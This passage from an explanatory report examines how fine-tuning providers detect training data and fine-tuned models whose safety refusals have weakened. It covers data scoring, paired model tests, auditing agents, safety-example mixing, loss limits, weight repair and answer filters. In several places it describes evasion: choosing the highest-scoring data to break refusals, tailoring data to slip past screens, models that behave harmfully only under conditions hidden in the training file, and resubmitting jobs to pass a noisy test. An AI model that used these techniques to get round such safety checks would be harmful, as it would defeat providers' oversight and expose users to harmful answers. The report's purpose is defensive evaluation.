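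The total wouldn't reliably predict the damage either. Guan and colleagues found that harm peaked when they trained on the 50 to 100 highest-scoring Dolly examples and gradually declined as they added more from further down the ranking. They suggest that the later examples diluted the damaging ones. The damage also depends on the training settings. With gentler training, SQSD still ranked the five groups correctly, but the highest group's ASR was 13.9% instead of about 70%. The same file, with the same scores, could therefore pose a serious or minor risk depending on the training job.

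Some of the damage may depend on the file as a whole, as with the shortcuts in the work on safety offset learning. A shortcut exists only as a pattern across many examples, so it is not obvious how scoring each example separately could detect it.

### Lost data and false alarms

Tulu 3 is a general collection, so a developer can drop a fifth of it without losing any particular skill. Removing examples is riskier for a customer who has only 500, all of one task. DataShield tends to rank brainstorming as risky and classification as safe, so a company that wants a brainstorming assistant could lose much of its data, while one that sorts support tickets might lose almost none.

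The compliance shift could especially disadvantage customers who want to correct over-refusals, because the score measures how far the customer's response is from the model's. A high score may be fair, because the examples might also weaken other refusals, but the provider would be rejecting the correction the customer wanted to make.

The time needed to compute the scores is a smaller obstacle. DataShield needed half an hour on one processor to rank 10,000 Alpaca examples with Llama 3, so a file of a thousand would take about three minutes. The gradient method from He and colleagues took three and a half hours for the same 10,000. SEAL, which trains a separate ranking model, took forty hours on two processors.

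Screening whole jobs is a different problem, because most customers' files are presumably not very damaging. None of the tests above gives a detection rate for jobs, so the following numbers are hypothetical. Suppose a provider runs 10,000 jobs, and 1% of them would seriously weaken the model's refusals. Suppose also that the screen detects 90% of the damaging jobs and wrongly flags 5% of the others.

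| | Damaging jobs | Other jobs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Passed | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 flagged jobs, about 15%, are actually damaging. In general, if $p$ is the share of damaging jobs, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, the share of flagged jobs that are damaging is

$$\frac{pd}{pd + (1-p)f}$$

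Lowering false alarms to 1% would raise the share of flagged jobs that are damaging to about 48%. The share of all jobs that are damaging matters just as much. Because ordinary instruction data can weaken refusals, that share could be far above 1%, depending on how much damage the provider tolerates. If one job in five were damaging, the original screen would be right about 82% of the time when it flagged a job.

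If only 15% of flagged jobs are damaging, automatic rejection would be hard to justify, because it would turn away more than five harmless customers for every damaging job it stopped. A flag could still be useful if it led only to closer examination. The provider would then examine 585 jobs instead of 10,000, though it would miss ten damaging ones.

### Customers who adapt

A score that identifies risky data for removal can also be used to select that data for misuse. The formula from He and colleagues was first used to select examples that break a model's refusals, and Zhang and colleagues tested DataShield by training on the examples it ranked most dangerous. Wang, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious customer could use SQSD in the same way.

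The tests of DataShield, SQSD and SafeTulu used public datasets whose makers weren't trying to evade a score, whereas a determined customer might try to. Wang and colleagues have shown that harmless data can be tailored to a particular model, although they aimed to weaken refusals, not to get past an effect-based screen. Such data might well receive a high compliance shift score, because it pairs refused requests with helpful answers, and it would be useful to test this. A harder test would use data chosen by a customer who knows how the score works.

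The provider can make this harder by keeping its reference examples private and not telling customers which examples scored highest, though honest customers would then have more trouble fixing their files. Even so, a customer who can upload many files learns something from every acceptance and rejection.

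## What can a provider check besides the uploaded text?

A provider can test the fine-tuned model instead of predicting its behavior from the file. It can also add safety examples to the training data, limit how far refusals may weaken during training, repair the model afterwards, or filter its answers when customers use it. All of these can catch or reduce damage that a content filter misses. But a test of a few hundred requests is less precise than it looks, and several of the other measures make the model less useful to honest customers.

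### What OpenAI and Microsoft check

OpenAI and Microsoft both test a fine-tuned model before they let the customer deploy it. OpenAI sorts the results into 13 categories, such as violence, self-harm instructions and advice on illicit acts, and each category has its own pass threshold. If too many examples in a category fail, the company blocks the model and tells the customer which categories failed. It also advises customers to run their own evaluations.

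According to Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, as of November 2025 the company simulated a conversation with the fine-tuned model and looked for harmful answers involving violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, or self-harm. Customers couldn't change the thresholds. Microsoft can also check a model partway through training. When a customer pauses a job, the company saves the current version, which the customer can deploy after a safety evaluation.

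Microsoft screens the training file too, and OpenAI appears to do the same. In 2025, users on OpenAI's developer forum complained that the company had rejected their files as unsafe. One said the file had already passed OpenAI's public moderation tool. If that report is right, the check on training files differs from the public tool and may be stricter.

Neither company states its thresholds in its description of the test, so an outsider can't tell how much a model's refusals could weaken before it failed. Both describe a limit on the fine-tuned model's failures, with no comparison to the original model. If the limit were 10%, fine-tuning could raise a model's rate of harmful answers from 1% to 9% and the model would still pass.

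Which harm categories a provider checks may matter more than the threshold it sets. Qi and colleagues found that harmless data weakened refusals most for requests about malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning. None of these fits clearly into Microsoft's four categories. OpenAI's list matches better because it includes illicit advice and propaganda.

Google and Amazon have also offered fine-tuning. Their checks and their terms for new customers may differ, so the other two companies' practices can't be assumed to hold across the industry.

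### Is fine-tuning still open to new customers?

On 7 May 2026, OpenAI stopped accepting fine-tuning jobs from organizations that had never fine-tuned a model, and on 2 July it also excluded those that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new jobs until 6 January 2027. Their models will keep working until OpenAI retires the underlying model, which for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 will be on 14 January 2027. OpenAI also plans to close its evaluation tool on 30 November 2026, so customers who want to follow its advice to test their models will need another tool.

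Microsoft's position is less clear. In February, Microsoft's davevoutila (2026) announced in *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* that the company would keep training open on those two models for current customers, but that doesn't settle whether a new customer can fine-tune other models there.

### How precise is a test of a few hundred requests?

The simplest test measures a fine-tuned model's ASR on a set of harmful requests. If the requests are a random sample of those that users might send, the 95% interval around the measured rate $\hat{p}$ is roughly

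$$\hat{p} \pm 1.96 \sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of requests. Suppose the model answers 30 of 300. The measured ASR is 10%, the square root comes to 1.7 percentage points, and the interval runs from 6.6% to 13.4%. The table gives the margin in percentage points for other cases.

| Measured ASR | 100 requests | 300 requests | 1,000 requests | 3,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
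| 5% | ±4.3 | ±2.5 | ±1.4 | ±0.8 |
| 10% | ±5.9 | ±3.4 | ±1.9 | ±1.1 |
| 30% | ±9.0 | ±5.2 | ±2.8 | ±1.6 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many requests. The current margin is small enough to detect the largest losses in the experiments above, where the ASR rose by fifty points or more, but too large to tell a rate of 8% from one of 12%. If a provider blocks any model that answers more than 10% of 300 requests, a model with a true rate of 12% will pass about 16% of the time, and one with a true rate of 8% will fail about 9% of the time. If customers can resubmit and the provider draws new requests each time, a customer whose models all have a true rate of 12% has about an even chance of getting at least one through in four attempts.

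Setting a separate threshold for each category requires much larger tests. HEx-PHI has 30 requests per category, and a model that refuses all 30 could still have a true attack success rate of nearly 10% in that category. Separate thresholds also give honest customers more chances to fail. If each of 13 category tests wrongly failed a good model 1% of the time, and the errors were independent, about 12% of good models would fail at least one test.

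A provider can get more out of the same requests by giving them to the original model too. Let $b$ be the number that only the fine-tuned model answers and $c$ the number that only the original answers. The rise in ASR is $(b-c)/n$, and its standard error is about

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Suppose the original model answers 18 of 300 harmful requests and the fine-tuned model answers 30, a rise of 4 points. If each model got a different set of requests, the margin of error would be 4.3 points, so the rise could be chance. Now suppose both models get the same 300 requests, and only the fine-tuned model answers 14 of them, while only the original answers 2. The margin of error falls to 2.6 points, so the rise is unlikely to be chance. The provider can also read those 14 answers to check whether they give harmful help.

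These margins of error account only for chance in which requests the test includes. They don't account for the judge's mistakes, which can push every measurement in the same direction. Researchers also face variation between training runs. Cao and colleagues found that repeated runs on the same data gave quite different results. A provider can ignore this variation because it tests the very model that it will serve.

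### What a fixed test can miss

Testing only in English would have missed the rise in harmful Korean answers that Nikkumbh and colleagues measured. A provider could at least test in the languages of the customer's file, but even that would be incomplete, because Hawkins and colleagues found effects that varied a lot by model and language. The customer also usually writes the system prompt for the deployed model, so a provider that tests with its own cautious prompt may see safer answers than the customer's users will.

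Deliberately weakened models are harder to catch. Egler and colleagues describe an audit in which a fine-tuned model gave harmful answers to 10% of requests under ordinary conditions and 84% under conditions the auditor had taken from the training file. The original model gave no harmful answers under either set of conditions. A provider that ran the same standard test on every model would have seen only the 10% rate.

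Accidental damage is probably easier to find with a fixed test. Most of the harmless datasets described earlier weakened refusals of plain, direct requests, which are the kind these tests contain. A provider should still keep some of its test requests private, because a model can learn to refuse a known list without becoming safer in general.

### An auditor that investigates each job

Egler and colleagues' auditing agent, an AI reviewer, can avoid some limits of a fixed test because it chooses its own tests. It could read the training file, send the same question to the original and fine-tuned models, and run the HEx-PHI benchmark either unchanged or adapted to what it had found in the file.

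The table shows the share of audits of deliberate attacks that the agent detected, at three rates of false alarm on ordinary jobs.

| Tools | No false alarms | 1% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed test only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Questions to both models only | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Questions and training examples | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Questions, examples and fixed test | 1.9% | 35.6% | 58.8% |
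| Questions, examples and adapted test | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

Questioning the models was nearly useless when the agent couldn't see the fine-tuning file, because it had no basis for choosing questions. The adapted test helped most when the provider could tolerate no false alarms, raising detection from 1.9% to 45.3%.

The headline detection rate of 56.2% is fragile because it depends on allowing one false alarm in a hundred audits. With none allowed, the same tools detected only 6.2%. Even if we treat the audits as independent, one false alarm in a hundred is compatible with a true false-alarm rate anywhere from almost zero to about 5%. The agent with the adapted test looks like the safer choice, since its detection rate hardly depended on whether that one false alarm was allowed.

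Repeating the audit also helped. Egler and colleagues had ten agents audit each job using only questions and training examples. They gave the agents' conclusions to another agent, which could read the full records and investigate further. This detected 49.4% of the attacks with no false alarms, while a single agent with the same tools detected 5.6%.

Subtle damage from harmless data is still hard to detect. In one audit of the Alpaca fine-tuning job, the fine-tuned model listed ways to destroy property in reply to a disguised request that the original model had refused. The experiment counted high risk scores for that job as false alarms, so it provides no detection rate for this kind of damage.

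A skilled auditor can get a harmful answer out of many models, including ones that fine-tuning has barely changed, so one bad answer is weak grounds for blocking a job. It would be sensible for the auditing agent to suggest which conditions to test, and for the provider to compare the attack success rates of the original and fine-tuned models under those conditions.

### Adding safety examples to the training data

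A provider can add safety examples to the customer's file before training. In *GR-SAP*, Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026) used examples that the model had mostly written itself. They prompted the aligned model to write safety-related requests and then answer them. They used a moderation classifier to find unsafe answers and replaced those with safe ones. These examples made up 10% of the training data, and the rest came from harmless tasks such as mathematics and medical questions.

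With Llama 3 8B, this lowered the average share of harmful answers after training from 6.28% to 0.58%, and accuracy on the tasks changed by about one point or less. When Fang and colleagues dropped the examples with unsafe answers instead of correcting them, the share was 4.99%. So the method seems to work mainly by correcting answers to requests the model already handled badly, and much less by reinforcing what it already did well.

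The benefit of adding safety examples depends heavily on the model. They reduced the share of requests that got harmful answers from 16.41% to 10.70% for Qwen2.5 7B, and from 45.54% to 13.68% for Mistral 7B. A provider can't count on adding more to reduce the remaining harmful answers. When safety examples made up 30% of the data instead of 10%, Llama 3's share of harmful answers on one difficult test rose from 0.86% to 8.07%.

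### Limiting the loss during training

Adding examples does not guarantee a limit on how far refusals may weaken. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) set an explicit limit in *Beyond Average Safety*. They kept a collection of harmful requests with safe responses and measured how much the loss on each response had risen since the start of training.

An average can hide serious failures. Suppose there are a hundred safe responses. If the loss rises by 0.1 on each, the average rise is 0.1. If it rises by 2 on five of them and stays the same on the others, the average is also 0.1, but the model has become about seven times less likely to give those five responses. Entesari and Fazlyab therefore limited the share of responses with a large rise:

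$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left\{ \ell_i(\theta) - \ell_i(\theta_0) > \tau \right\} \le \alpha$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the loss on safe response $i$, $\theta_0$ is the starting model, $\tau$ is the largest acceptable rise in loss, and $\alpha$ is the share of responses that may exceed that rise. The bracketed term equals 1 when the rise exceeds $\tau$ and 0 otherwise. This count has no useful gradient, so the method replaces it with a smoother function that is never smaller than the count. If a training step stays within the limit, the method leaves it unchanged. Otherwise, it makes the smallest correction that brings the step back within the limit.

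In one experiment, Qwen3.5 4B was trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative, using a file in which half of the examples were openly harmful. Ordinary training raised the share of harmful answers from 35.0% to 54.6%. With the limit, the share was 34.0%, and the model still classified 95.7% of reviews correctly, compared with 97.3% after ordinary training.

That is a strong result on a harsh test, but 5% to 50% of each file was openly harmful, and a content filter would catch much of that material. The experiments didn't test whether the limit works equally well when the damage comes from harmless-looking data, which is the case that matters to a provider here.

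Both methods also depend on good safety examples, and BeaverTails, a popular public dataset, did badly in each study. When Fang and colleagues mixed it into Llama 3's training data, harmful answers rose to 31.60%, five times the share with no safety examples. Entesari and Fazlyab prepared their models before the main training with BeaverTails responses labelled as safe, which raised Llama 3.1 8B's share of harmful answers from 55.3% to 78.6%. Their method then held the model at about that level, as intended, but a provider would want to keep it at its original level.

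### Repairing the model afterwards

If a finished model fails its test, the provider can try to repair it without more training. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, calculated a direction in the original model's internal activity by subtracting the average for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. They then changed selected weight matrices $W$ in the fine-tuned model so that they produce more activity along that direction:

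$$W' = W + \lambda \, v v^{\top} W$$

where $v$ is the direction, scaled to length 1, and $\lambda$ sets the strength. If a matrix's output has a component of 5 along $v$ and $\lambda$ is 0.2, the component becomes 6, and everything at right angles to $v$ stays the same. The calculation takes one or two minutes on a single processor for a small model, and the provider can reuse the result for every fine-tuned version of the same original.

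They tested the repair on eight public models derived from Llama 3.2 1B. On a scale where 100 means no harmful answers, the original chat model scored 55.8 and the eight derived models averaged 50.9. The repair raised that average to 59.3, above the original's score, but the repaired models still gave harmful answers to about 41% of the test requests. The scores may also be unreliable, because the three judge models that scored the answers all agreed on only 22.4% of them.

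The repair's main limit is over-refusal. On four models derived from Qwen3.5 27B, the repair improved the safety score by 5.6 points, but the score for answering harmless requests that sound harmful fell by 7.6 points. A few of the small models also got worse on average across safety, over-refusal and capability. A provider would therefore have to retest each model after repairing it, on harmless requests as well as harmful ones.

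### Filtering the deployed model's answers

Content moderation is better suited to a deployed model's answers than to harmless-looking training data, because a harmful answer contains content that a classifier can detect. A filter can block that answer whatever caused it, even if every earlier check failed. Egler and colleagues left monitoring deployed models to later work.

A filter blocks most of a weakened model's harmful answers, but users still receive more of them than they would from the original model with the same filter. If a model answers a share $a$ of harmful requests and the filter misses a share $m$ of harmful answers, users receive harmful answers to a share $am$ of their harmful requests. Guan and colleagues found that three classifiers missed between 5% and 9% of openly harmful examples, so this calculation uses 7% for $m$. If fine-tuning raised the ASR ($a$) from 5% to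 40%, the share of harmful requests that get harmful answers would rise eightfold, from 0.35% to 2.8%.

### Cost, delay, privacy and the burden on customers

The provider tests or audits a model once, but a filter has to run on every answer for as long as the model is in use. According to Egler and colleagues, a simple audit costs about $1 and takes several minutes, while the fine-tuning jobs in their study cost $120 on average. Ten audits and a final review would presumably cost a little over $10. That is cheap compared with a $120 job, but not compared with training on a file of fifty examples, which costs far less. If a filter cost a hundredth of a cent per answer (an invented figure), its total cost would pass that of one simple audit after 10,000 answers.

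| Measure | Cost and delay | What the provider has to read | Main burden on honest customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed test | Several hundred answers and a judge, once per model | Answers to its own requests | A good model may fail by chance |
| Auditing agent | About $1 and several minutes for a simple audit | Training examples and test answers | False alarms and further questions |
| Added safety examples | Slightly more training | Nothing extra | Possible over-refusal |
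| Limit during training | About twice the time per training step | Nothing extra | Lower accuracy on some tasks |
| Repair afterwards | Minutes per original model, then a new test | Nothing extra | More over-refusal in some models |
| Filter on answers | A check on every answer | Users' conversations | Blocked or delayed answers |

The filter differs from the other checks in the table in how it affects privacy. A hospital that has agreed to share a training file may not want the provider to read its patients' questions every day. Tests before deployment can be much less intrusive. Microsoft ran its evaluations in a private workspace for each customer, in the same region as the customer's service, and kept only a record of whether the model could be deployed. This protects the customer, but the records then don't show whether a model passed narrowly or clearly.

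A filter that checks the complete answer also delays it for the user. If the filter instead checks the text as it appears, the user may see the start of a harmful answer before the filter stops it.

Safety checks will sometimes fail an honest customer's fine-tuning job for reasons unrelated to the data. In May 2026, a user of OpenAI's forum reported that jobs were failing because of internal errors in a check called refusals_v3. Microsoft reduces the burden on customers by not charging for jobs that fail its safety checks. A strict content check would also reject some ordinary data. When Egler and colleagues ran OpenAI's moderation tool on HelpSteer, a public dataset they used for one of their ordinary jobs, it flagged 10.75% of the examples, including a passage reflecting on what death is.

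Measures that change the training can keep a model from learning the customer's task, which is less visible than a rejected file. Entesari and Fazlyab trained Qwen3.5 4B on mathematics problems mixed with harmful examples. With the limit, the model's rate of harmful answers was 36.0%, compared with 63.7% after ordinary training, but it solved only 26.7% of the problems instead of 63.3%. A customer who paid for a mathematics tutor would probably rather have a file rejected with an explanation than receive, without warning, a model that had failed to learn.

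For most providers, it seems best to start by running the same tests on the original and fine-tuned models. This costs little, doesn't involve reading users' conversations, and directly measures how much fine-tuning has weakened the model's refusals. The provider could then use the auditing agent only for jobs with an unclear result or a suspicious file, and add filters where a single harmful answer could do serious harm.

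### When customers hold the weights

Someone who downloads an open model and trains it on their own computers can skip all of these checks. They don't upload a file, no company tests the result, and they can remove an added filter or repair. People who want a safe model can still add safety examples or limit the loss during training, but these methods don't stop someone who wants to remove the refusals. As OpenAI closes its service, some of its customers may move to open models and fine-tune them without OpenAI's checks.

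Han and Takahashi consider organizations that deploy a fine-tuned model from a public website, often without knowing how it was trained. Such an organization is the last one able to check the model. It may not have the training file, in which case it can't screen the data and can give an auditing agent little to examine. But it has the finished weights and can usually download the original model, so it can run the same paired test as a provider.

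A provider shouldn't rely on the model's description. Among the public models that Han and Takahashi tested, one derived from Llama 3.2 1B scored 14 points lower on safety than the original chat model, and another scored 6 points higher. Neither the stated purpose nor the presence of a safety note reliably showed what had changed. They suggest that the provider apply a ready-made repair for that family of models, then decide whether to release or block the model.
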